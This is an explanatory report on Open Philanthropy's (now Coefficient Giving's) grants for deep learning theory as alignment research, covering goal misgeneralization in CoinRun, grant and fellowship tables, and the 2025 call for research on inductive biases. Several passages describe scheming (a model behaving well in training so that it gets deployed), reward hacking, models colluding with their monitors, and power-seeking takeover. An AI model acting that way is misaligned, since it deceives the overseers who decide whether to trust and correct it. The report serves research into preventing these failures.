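# Open Philanthropy's university grants for deep learning theory as AI alignment research

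## The funder, the alignment problem and learning theory

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2017 it funded university groups to study how neural networks, the kind of software behind most current AI systems, learn from data and why they often work on data they were not trained on. It filed these grants under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists also study these questions for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and people who worry about that risk disagree about whether the grants funded research on it or only general research on neural networks.

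### Whose money it was

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

Open Philanthropy's staff looked for grants and made the case for them, and Good Ventures kept paying for them. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Open Philanthropy's first director of communications writes that for most of its history the organization worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". That is presumably why the older grant pages use the word "recommending", and why one payment can be listed twice. For example, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the same $500,000 that Open Philanthropy announced for that institute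 in 2016.

Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give more than $4 billion. Going by the figures in Forbes India's *Change agents*, they have about $21 billion left, counting both Moskovitz's own fortune and the foundation. The foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they did this partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

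Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025. By then it was also advising other donors, who had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organization. The university grants that began in 2017 were made under the Open Philanthropy name.

In an early version of its programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to support technical research that could reduce the risk of accidents, along with work on strategy and policy. By spring 2025 it counted more than 310 grants in the programme, worth over $450 million. The programme has since become a fund that other donors can join. Its page, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, reports more than 570 grants and includes support for "capacity building", meaning the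 growth of a field of researchers. A grant's listing under this programme therefore doesn't show whether the funder expects the results to reduce risk or wants to bring more researchers into the field.

### What alignment means

In a list of research topics for applicants to its AI fellowship, Open Philanthropy defined alignment as building AI that will "robustly try" to do what its designers had in mind, and will keep doing so once it is far more capable than they are. The word "try" excludes incompetence, so a chess program that plays badly isn't misaligned. "Robustly" is the hard part, because the AI has to keep behaving well in situations its designers never tested.

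*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent (a program that chooses actions) can fail to pursue the intended goal when conditions differ from training. The researchers used CoinRun, a small video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agent learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin at random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

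"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same points on every training level, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen a success. On the new levels, the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues think this sort of failure might be more dangerous than an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent would have fallen into the first pit, because a capable system can do more than cause accidents. It can use its capabilities to pursue the wrong goal.

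A success rate alone can hide the problem even after the coin has moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with 100,000 training levels, the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, since an agent crossing a level will often run into the coin on the way. The researchers thought the extra 3.63 points could plausibly come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

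The result has held up elsewhere, and in this game there is a simple fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by moving the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But this fix requires knowing what to vary, which the researchers knew in CoinRun because they had planted the coincidence themselves. A model trained on a large part of the internet's text will have been exposed to a great many such coincidences, and nobody has a list of them.

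Open Philanthropy called this kind of failure "competent misgeneralization" in its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. It also described a worse case, "deceptive misgeneralization", in which a sophisticated system ends up with undesirable objectives and behaves well throughout training because good behaviour gets it deployed, after which it can pursue those objectives more effectively. The more common term is scheming. The CoinRun agent did not scheme, as it had no representation of its trainers to deceive. In either case, though, good behaviour in training fits both the system the designers wanted and one they would never have released.

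### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so is the output. The training data consist of examples, such as passages of text in which the network has to predict the next word. A formula turns the gap between the network's answer and the right one into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that does. The computer repeats this until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out. The CoinRun agent learned by a related method, reinforcement learning, in which points in the game replace right answers.

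Developers choose a network's training data, loss and shape, but they don't write a goal into the network, and its finished parameters come with no description of what they do. The usual check is to measure the network's performance on test data, which is held back from training.

*Generalization* is how well a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. A model that does well in training may still generalize poorly, because a network with enough parameters can memorize its training examples and fail on new ones.

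Inputs are *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different source or situation than the training data. A new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place is still in-distribution, while a level with the coin in the middle is out-of-distribution. An agent that does well on test levels of the first kind may still fail on the second.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Training had given it no reason to rank colour above shape or shape above colour, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

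*Training-data attribution* methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, such a method should identify the documents that pushed it towards that answer. The methods rely on estimates because measuring each document's effect directly would mean removing it and retraining the model, which would take far too much computation for a large model.

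Of these four, inductive bias is perhaps the most closely tied to the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that the other preconditions are easy to meet, since most real problems need varied training data and complex environments contain many stand-ins for the intended goal. They expect the outcome to depend mostly on whether the biases of the model and the training method favour the stand-in, for instance because it is simpler to learn. They don't claim to have a theory for predicting which goal an agent will learn.

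### Two places to start

Learning theory tries to explain why a trained network learned what it did and why it performs as it does. The most ambitious recent statement of the programme is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which argues for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that closely predicts experimental results from first principles. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, and compares mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to identify the mechanisms inside, to biology. It expresses the hope that a mature theory will be useful across machine learning. Many people in the field probably share that hope without thinking about catastrophic risk.

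Alignment-specific theory starts from the safety problem. Researchers suppose a system far more capable than its designers and try to work out what would have to be true of it before anyone could rely on it. One branch, agent foundations, is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up the subject long before most academics did. Its problems include how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it doesn't have the computing power to check, and how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Neither problem is stated in terms of neural networks or training data. The Alignment Research Center also starts from the safety problem, but its search for ways to explain a model's behaviour is closer to actual networks.

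Open Philanthropy's early funding for theory went to alignment-specific research. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations" about the research. Its technical advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably, according to the funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Further grants in 2019 and 2020 brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million across four awards.

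The advisers' view is almost enough on its own to suggest funding learning theory, because if companies are going to build neural networks, a theory of neural networks looks like the safer thing to fund. Open Philanthropy's own account of alignment also left room for such a theory. Its fellowship topics included reliable behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution and how a model's decisions depend on its training data. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed the "theoretical study of inductive biases" as one of 21 areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which had a budget of roughly $40 million. It asked for work on why models generalize well or badly and on how likely scheming is, but did not star the area as one of its favourites.

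The funder never switched completely from one kind of theory to the other. In July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), a nonprofit about a month old called Resolution announced a $160 million grant, which the funder's chief executive called the funder's largest for technical AI safety so far. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises partly automated alignment theory together with rigorous experiments. The grant is roughly eleven times the MIRI total, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

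### Substitute or new label

Whether learning theory was a credible substitute for alignment-specific theory is a separate question from whether it was ordinary science under a new label, though people often argue as if they had to choose between the two.

Whether learning theory can substitute for alignment research depends on whether it answers the same questions. That should be judged by its results, regardless of who paid for the work or what the researchers had in mind. One test is whether a theory of generalization could have predicted, before anyone moved the coin, that the CoinRun agent would run past it. Another is whether an account of inductive biases could estimate the probability of scheming in a model whose good behaviour in training is no evidence either way. Attribution methods would have to trace a worrying output to its sources accurately enough for someone to act on the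 findings.

The relabelling question is whether the alignment label changed the work. Answering it requires looking at what the groups did before the grants, what they did afterwards, and what they would have done without the money. Grantmakers call the difference a grant makes its additionality. Even a very good theorem isn't evidence of additionality if its author would have proved it anyway on a government grant.

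The answers can combine in any way. A theorist with no interest in AI risk may produce the result that alignment needs, in which case the work is a good substitute but the grant may still have changed nothing. Or a grant may lead a whole laboratory to work on alignment, and the laboratory may find that its mathematics doesn't explain how models behave outside their training data. Critics and defenders of the grants therefore need separate evidence on whether the research is useful for alignment and whether it would have happened without Open Philanthropy's money.

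## Which university grants were made and how they were described

Seven grants to professors at six universities funded work on or near the theory of deep learning. Quotations in the table are Open Philanthropy's own words. The Princeton entry comes from *Princeton University — Scalable Oversight Research*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's grants database. The grant is undated there.

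| Date | University and lead researcher | Amount | Duration | Funder's description of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Stanford, Percy Liang | $1,337,600 | 4 years | "AI safety and alignment" |
| March 2020 | Johns Hopkins, Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard | $55,000 | not stated | "principles underlying neural network training and performance" |
| December 2020 | Toronto, Chris Maddison | $520,000 | 4 years | "understanding, predicting, and controlling machine learning systems" |
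| April 2021 | Cambridge, David Krueger | $250,000 | 4 years | "machine learning research" |
| 2021 | Stanford, Percy Liang (renewal) | $1,500,000 | 3 years | "AI safety and alignment" |
| August 2023 | Maryland, Tom Goldstein | $350,000 | 3 years | "how neural networks generalize" |
| undated | Princeton, Jason Lee | $100,000 | not stated | "empirical and theoretical research on scalable oversight of AI" |

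The seven grants total about $4.1 million, which is less than 1% of the $450 million that Open Philanthropy had put into its AI programme by spring 2025, and less than a third of its general support for MIRI. More than two-thirds of the $4.1 million went to Liang at Stanford, and the topics he proposed in 2017 weren't deep learning theory in the narrow sense. The grants to Johns Hopkins and Maryland, whose descriptions name the subject most directly, total $405,000.

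### The Stanford grant

Open Philanthropy gave computer scientist Percy Liang $25,000 in March 2017 so that he could spend substantial time on its process for deciding whether to give him a larger grant. The larger grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021, at roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year, and supported Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work it funded.

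Open Philanthropy described this grant as one of a number it planned for "top AI researchers". It said the grants were meant to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and further establish AI safety as a research field. Building a pipeline and establishing a field are about people and academic standing, so both could have gone well even if Liang's technical results had never helped anyone align a model, as long as his students stayed in the area.

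The funder asked Liang which problems he wanted to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. He proposed to start with some of these four:

- robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong
- verification of how people implement machine-learning systems, which means checking that the software really does what its authors meant it to do
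- "knowing what you don't know", or models whose confidence matches how often they are right
- "natural language" supervision, in which people set a system's goals through dialogue, in English or a specially designed language

None of the four topics is a theory of why trained networks generalize. Adversarial robustness and calibrated confidence are the closest, since both matter most on inputs that differ from the training data. At about that time, Liang was also working on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Open Philanthropy didn't list them among the topics it was funding, though the grant's terms were probably loose enough for him to spend the money on them.

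Liang had two arguments for his topics. First, he thought they allowed progress that experiments could verify, and that the general principles behind that progress were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. Second, he expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, which might attract more and better researchers to work on them. Open Philanthropy noted that the effect on catastrophic risk would be much harder to evaluate than the technical progress. This leaves the first argument incomplete, because an ordinary machine-learning grant might also have funded the measurable technical progress.

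The funder stated its doubts in the grant announcement, which is unusual. It had "some disagreements" with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important and promising, and attributed them largely to differing intuitions. Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal. Both were largely positive and recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts of the proposal. Liang had already persuaded Daniel Dewey, the program officer, that a line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful.

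Open Philanthropy thought it would get more value from leaving Liang's directions relatively open, and having him talk to its advisers, its other grantees and other AI research organizations, than from settling them in advance. It was "highly confident" that he understood and shared its interests and values, so in effect it was backing his judgement. The list of topics is therefore fairly weak evidence of which research Open Philanthropy regarded as alignment research, since it didn't fully agree with the list.

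Open Philanthropy's plans for review were similarly open, and it named no technical result without which the grant would count as a failure. It expected an in-depth update about every six months, with informal conversations about once a month if both sides had time. It wanted to know how the research was going, whether the team saw its problems differently, whether its priorities had changed, and whether the funder could help in other ways. At the end of the grant, it would decide on renewal based on the technical advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's proposed next steps, and how well the programme had served as a pipeline for students. It thought the most likely reason for stopping would be Liang deciding that alignment research wasn't a good fit for him or his students.

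Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years. It hoped the money would accelerate progress on technical problems and help build the pipeline, two of its three goals from 2017. The three-sentence announcement contains nothing about how the first four years had gone. Presumably the advisers were satisfied, but an outsider can't tell whether the research or the students had impressed them.

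### One-sentence descriptions

The other grants in the table have no such record. Good Ventures published only one sentence about the Johns Hopkins work itself, describing the $55,000 as support for the "initial research" of Kaplan and Ménard. That suggests seed money for a project that had barely begun. The research concerned the principles behind how neural networks train and perform, which is learning theory on almost any definition, and nothing in the sentence connects it to safety.

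The Toronto grant went to Chris Maddison, a 2018 Open Philanthropy AI fellow. According to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*, the money would let three students and a postdoctoral researcher work with him. $130,000 a year is not much for four people, so other funds may well have covered part of the cost. The word "controlling" in the description suggests an interest in safety, but an engineer who wanted a more dependable image classifier could also use it.

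Good Ventures describes the Cambridge grant only as support for David Krueger's "machine learning research", the vaguest of the seven descriptions. Yet Krueger's laboratory has an obvious interest in alignment, since he was the doctoral supervisor of Lauro Langosco, first author of the CoinRun study. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the award to April 2021 and lists Dewey as the staff member who investigated it.

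The Maryland grant has the most direct wording, but Open Philanthropy made it through a call for researchers who had grants from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and who were in difficulty after the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy was therefore choosing among people whom another funder had already picked, and it had a reason to help them that was unrelated to their subject. It still had to decide that Goldstein's work belonged in its AI-risk programme, but the grant is weaker evidence of a plan to fund generalization theory than its title suggests.

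Jason Lee at Princeton works on the theory of deep learning, but his grant was for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Longterm Wiki lists it as one of three grants for the same work. Another was probably the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for Samet Oymak's "empirical and theoretical research" on scalable oversight and AI control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Both grants funded theoretical work on scalable oversight, which is widely accepted as an alignment problem.

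### The 2021 call and the 2022 awards

Open Philanthropy's largest round of university funding in this area came from its 2021 request for proposals. Anyone could apply, in academia or outside it, for up to $1 million over up to two years. Open Philanthropy asked for projects in four directions:

- *Measuring and forecasting risks*, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in ways that nobody wanted, or goals that generalize wrongly
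- *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, for training systems on tasks that are too hard, slow or expensive for people to judge
- *Interpretability*, with a particular interest in methods that work on larger models
- *Truthful and honest AI*, or systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, without losing performance on standard tests

None of the four research directions was called theory, but a theorist of generalization could still have proposed relevant work. Misgeneralized behaviour was one of the risks to measure, and Open Philanthropy wanted interpretability research partly to keep large models from pursuing undesirable objectives in situations outside their training distribution.

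The call's requirements for relevance were much stricter than the grant descriptions suggest. Applicants had to set out their steps, the outcome they hoped for, and an "explanation of impact" connecting that outcome to one of the failures in the call, or to a lower chance that power-seeking AI systems would take most or all influence over the future away from people. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to use most of their pages for the steps and the outcome, but warned that it would examine the explanations of impact critically. Successful applicants had to send it a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

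Open Philanthropy announced the awards in April 2022, and the list has changed since. The earliest version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $14,459,002 and names 24 recipients. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072. That version adds Surya Ganguli of Stanford, David Krueger of Cambridge and Daniel Kang of Illinois, and omits four people who had been listed without an institution. The latest version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $16,604,737, updated in May 2025, and adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. The earliest and latest versions both give April 2022 as the award date, so someone who read only the latest list would wrongly conclude that Ganguli was on the original.

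At least three of the people on the latest list are known for theory or for data attribution:

- Roger Grosse of Toronto, whose group works on influence functions, is under interpretability.
- Ganguli, who uses methods from physics to study how networks learn, is under interpretability too.
- David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago is under measuring and forecasting risks. He is known for theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

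The lists have no project titles and no individual amounts. These headings are therefore the only public clue in them to what each person proposed, and calling the awards "theory funding" means going by the recipients' reputations. Ganguli may have proposed a piece of theory that sheds light on a network's internal mechanisms, or he may have proposed interpretability research of the usual kind. (Krueger, for what it's worth, is under truthful and honest AI.)

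The totals of $14 million to $17 million don't measure support for theory, because they cover the whole call, and most of the recipients work on language models, human feedback or other applied subjects. Under the default limit of $1 million per project, Grosse, Ganguli and McAllester received at most about $3 million between them, unless the funder made exceptions, and they could have received much less.

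### Doctoral fellowships

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students in machine learning directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which offered up to five years of support. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees, and invited students who already had funding to apply if the community appealed to them.

Between 2018 and 2022 the funder chose five classes:

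| Class | Fellows | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |

That makes about $8.6 million, roughly twice the sum of the grants to professors in the first table. More than 180 people applied for the seven places in 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had 397 applicants for a class it counted as four, though it published profiles of five. For five of the eleven students in the 2022 class, it split the cost equally with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on risks from AI.

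Several fellows were studying learning theory when the funder chose them. The closest match is Daniel Kunin, a Stanford student in the 2022 class whom Ganguli co-advised. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, Kunin used tools from physics to model how networks change during stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples because using all the data every time would be too slow. He was trying to connect these changes to "implicit biases", which are inductive biases that come from the training procedure itself, and which affect how the trained network generalizes and how robust it is. This is very close to the theoretical work on inductive biases that the funder asked for in its 2025 call.

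Two others in the same class had related interests. Langosco described his main interest as alignment and said he also studied "the science and theory of deep learning", meaning how these systems generalize and scale. Maksym Andriushchenko, in Lausanne, worked mainly on robustness and wanted to understand generalization better, including when the data change.

The earlier classes included students with similar interests. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* describes Clare Lyle at Oxford as interested in theoretical tools for understanding how modern methods generalize. In the same class, Stanislav Fort, another of Ganguli's students, wanted a scientific understanding of deep learning and also applied machine learning to X-ray astrophysics and quantum computing. Dami Choi, whom Maddison co-supervised in Toronto, hoped to use inductive bias to make training faster, more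 reliable and easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Andrew Ilyas as interested in the principles underlying modern machine learning, and Lydia Liu as interested in theoretical foundations for reliable and robust algorithms.

Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. It then gave them a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. A student's topic at the time of the award is therefore limited evidence that the funder considered it alignment research. The same classes also included students whose research had other aims. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was looking for ways to scale single networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman, a 2020 fellow,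 wanted to cut the cost of producing state-of-the-art models.

Much of the money for students and for professors went to the same few laboratories, as one would expect from a funder trying to build a pipeline of researchers. Kunin and Fort were both students of Ganguli. Langosco and another 2022 fellow, Usman Anwar, were students of Krueger. Liang advised Aditi Raghunathan (2018) and Qian Huang (2022).

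### The National Science Foundation programme

Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy expected the NSF to give the money to "foundational research projects" that look for ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems.

The programme was a partnership between the NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the NSF's call for proposals, gives a planned budget of $20 million over two fiscal years, with up to $1.5 million for each project. If Open Philanthropy's whole contribution went into the funding rounds for those two years, it made up a quarter of the budget.

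The NSF wrote rules that directly addressed the relabelling problem. It excluded proposals on learning systems that didn't also focus on safety, and work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Every applicant had to define safety for their system in plain English, list the conditions under which the safety guarantee would hold, and validate the method by simulation, prototyping and tests on actual systems. The list of behaviour to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the CoinRun failure. A mathematician who only wanted to explain why networks generalize would have had trouble qualifying. The NSF also excluded research on defence against adversaries, although adversarial robustness had been first on Liang's list in 2017.

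The programme funded some theory. The first eleven projects NSF selected shared $10.9 million. One of them, Harvard's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety*, sought mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour. Another, at Wisconsin, planned algorithms to detect out-of-distribution data. But many of the others were about self-driving cars, robots or power grids, where engineers have long worked on formal safety guarantees. None of the eleven summaries is mainly about explaining what neural networks learn and why.

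### After the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy explicitly asked for theory in its 2025 call, so later grants might show a change. A list of 25 grants on its website in November 2025 includes none for training-data attribution, and no title in it mentions generalization or inductive bias. Such grants could still be elsewhere in the database, which contains 2,625 grants by Longterm Wiki's count.

The list does contain a large theory grant of another kind. Good Ventures describes a grant of $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson, at the University of Texas at Austin, to study topics where AI safety meets computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. The grant is larger than any in the table of professors' grants, and its subject is closer to alignment-specific theory than to a theory of training. It's also unclear whether the grant is connected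 to the 2025 call. Good Ventures said that *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*, a May 2025 award for methods of removing knowledge or abilities from a model, came from that call, but its description of Aaronson's grant has no such statement.

On the November list, the awards most clearly related to learning theory went to Timaeus, an organization outside the universities. It received two grants totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses. Open Philanthropy says Timaeus aims to use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study the effects of training data and network architecture.

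Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has continued to fund some university work on generalization. Ohio State reports in its *Event Recap* that its faculty have received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for research on "AI generalization failures", unintended behaviour by AI agents, and language models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them. The university does not break down the total, and the research on generalization failures could just as well be experimental as theoretical.

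### Reading the short descriptions

For most of these grants, the only public link between the research and alignment is a sentence categorizing the grant under AI risk. Apart from that sentence, the descriptions of the Johns Hopkins, Toronto, Cambridge and Maryland grants read like those of ordinary computer science grants.

Open Philanthropy probably had reasons for its grants that it didn't publish. According to Longterm Wiki, the investigators on the Cambridge grant reviewed the published description but didn't write it, and the same was true of Open Philanthropy's 2021 fellowship announcement. Applicants in 2021 had to explain how their projects would reduce the risk, but the award lists include none of those explanations. The Stanford renewal was larger than the original grant, but its description was only three sentences long, while the original's was a long account that included goals,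 doubts and review plans. Open Philanthropy had probably stopped explaining its grants at length, since it is unlikely to have had less reason to support Liang after four years of regular updates than before it had seen any results.

Open Philanthropy's short grant descriptions leave outsiders without a standard for judging the grants. Suppose a group funded to study "how neural networks generalize" produced an excellent theory of performance on data that resemble the training data, but nothing about other data. Outsiders couldn't tell from the description whether Open Philanthropy would see this as a step towards alignment or as good science that missed the purpose of the grant.

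## The case that learning theory is alignment research

The short grant descriptions don't explain why learning theory belongs in a programme on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants to that year's call, does explain it, and so does AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute. At its strongest, the case goes like this:

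1. The most worrying kind of misalignment is a failure of generalization. A model behaves as intended in training and then pursues something else in a situation that training didn't cover.
2. Training data can't rule this out, because many different behaviours fit the data equally well.
3. Inductive biases settle which of those behaviours the model learns.
4. A theory of inductive biases would therefore predict when a model that looks aligned in training will stop being aligned, and which changes to training would prevent it.

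The claim about training data follows from how the loss is calculated. Suppose a network computes a function f and is trained on inputs x₁ to xₙ. Its loss depends only on its outputs f(x₁) to f(xₙ). If a function g equals zero on all n training inputs, then f + g has the same loss as f, whatever g does on other inputs. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" were two functions that differed only outside the training inputs.

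The claim about inductive biases is true almost by definition. AISI includes among these biases the network's architecture, the rule for updating its parameters, the order of the training data, and even the way software splits text into pieces. But these biases may not be regular enough for a theory to describe. AISI notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, and asks how much depends on the random parameters a network starts with. If a lot depends on them, even a very good theory could only give the probabilities of different solutions.

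A theory of biases would also have to cover data. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps only if simple functions tend to describe real-world data.

The claim that misalignment is a failure of generalization is the weakest of the four. If human raters reward confident answers even when the answers are wrong, and a model learns to give confident wrong answers everywhere, it has generalized perfectly from a bad signal. AISI concedes this in its section on misspecified goals, where it says that a perfectly generalizing system is still dangerous if its objective contradicts human values. So the claim covers only part of alignment, though that part includes the CoinRun failure and scheming.

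### Why testing may not be enough

Developers without a theory can test their models on more inputs, but they can't test every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but testing can miss rare failures even among sensible prompts. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one in a billion of the prompts that users send. A developer who samples a million of those prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen, but it would happen about once a day on a service that answers a billion prompts a day.

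Deliberately searching for bad inputs works better than random sampling, but Open Philanthropy warns that the search may still miss the worst ones, and that inputs that are rare in testing may become common once people use the system. Asking the model about its intentions doesn't solve the problem either. Open Philanthropy writes that as AI systems become more capable, people may have reason to distrust what they say. A scheming model would presumably give the same reassuring answers as one that wasn't scheming.

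Open Philanthropy thinks most current safety techniques rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and would break down for systems far beyond human ability. To trust such systems, people would need some way of predicting how they will act in new settings. Open Philanthropy compares them with nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of validated theories rather than direct trial and error. The comparison slightly overstates how developed learning theory is, since engineers had a good deal of tested physics before they built a reactor.

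The argument from scale also supports theory in general, not only the study of inductive biases. A method that examined a trained model and calculated how often it would misbehave might meet the same need without explaining how the model learned.

### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy wanted theoretical research on inductive biases to address three topics. The first was why networks generalize so well, especially out-of-distribution, and under what conditions they fail. The second was how likely scheming is to arise naturally, and how developers could change the odds. The third was what kinds of internal mechanism training tends to produce, so that interpretability researchers would know what to look for.

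Several of Open Philanthropy's seven example projects start from existing mathematics. A theorist could study how real deep learning differs from idealized versions, such as those in singular learning theory, or work out which logic circuits a network learns easily. Another project was to make specific, realistic assumptions about how new inputs will differ from the training data. The funder wrote that learning theory had historically offered limited insight when the two differ, but might offer more if the difference is suitably restricted.

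Other projects start from the safety problem. One would develop a theory of the biases of post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour with methods such as human feedback, because long-term goals might first form there. Another would study goals or personas that emerge while a model works through a long context. A third would take existing arguments that connect scheming with abstract biases, such as a preference for fast computations, and test whether anything similar holds in realistic training.

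The last project is harder to classify as alignment research. Classical learning theory gives worst-case guarantees, and real networks perform far better than those guarantees. Open Philanthropy offered to fund attempts to close this gap, while admitting that such questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI". It hoped the answers would lead to better theories of how networks learn and store information, which might help explain out-of-distribution behaviour. By this description, some of the eligible work was ordinary learning theory with a possible, indirect benefit for safety.

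The funder's conditions restricted the work more than its choice of topics did. Theorists had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and had to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. The work also had to be feasibly applicable to powerful systems such as language models. The funder preferred theorists who would test their ideas regularly, first on toy models and then on real language models as early as possible. Much of classical learning theory would probably fail these conditions.

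Even then, Open Philanthropy preferred, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments rather than mathematics. It wanted theory for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as those that would require searching every possible input, and for predictions that might still hold for superintelligent systems.

### Where the area ranked

Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 areas as favourites and marked three with a dagger, which meant a high bar for applicants. Inductive biases were among the ten with neither mark. It said the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of the most important research in the field, but it still advised applicants to choose a starred topic if they could.

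Open Philanthropy did star one other theoretical area, "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", and called it a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The problem is to estimate the probability that a model, given inputs from a precisely specified set, produces some output too rare to find by random sampling. "White-box" means that researchers may use the model's internal workings. Wu and Hilton, whose work defined the problem, found that the white-box methods did worse than a black-box method that oversamples the inputs most likely to produce the rare output. Open Philanthropy still preferred the white-box methods because they might work on behaviour too rare for any sampling method to find.

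One reason for the star may be that progress is easy to check. Researchers can test their methods on events just common enough to count by brute force and compare their estimates with the true frequency, whereas a theory of scheming has no known answer to check against.

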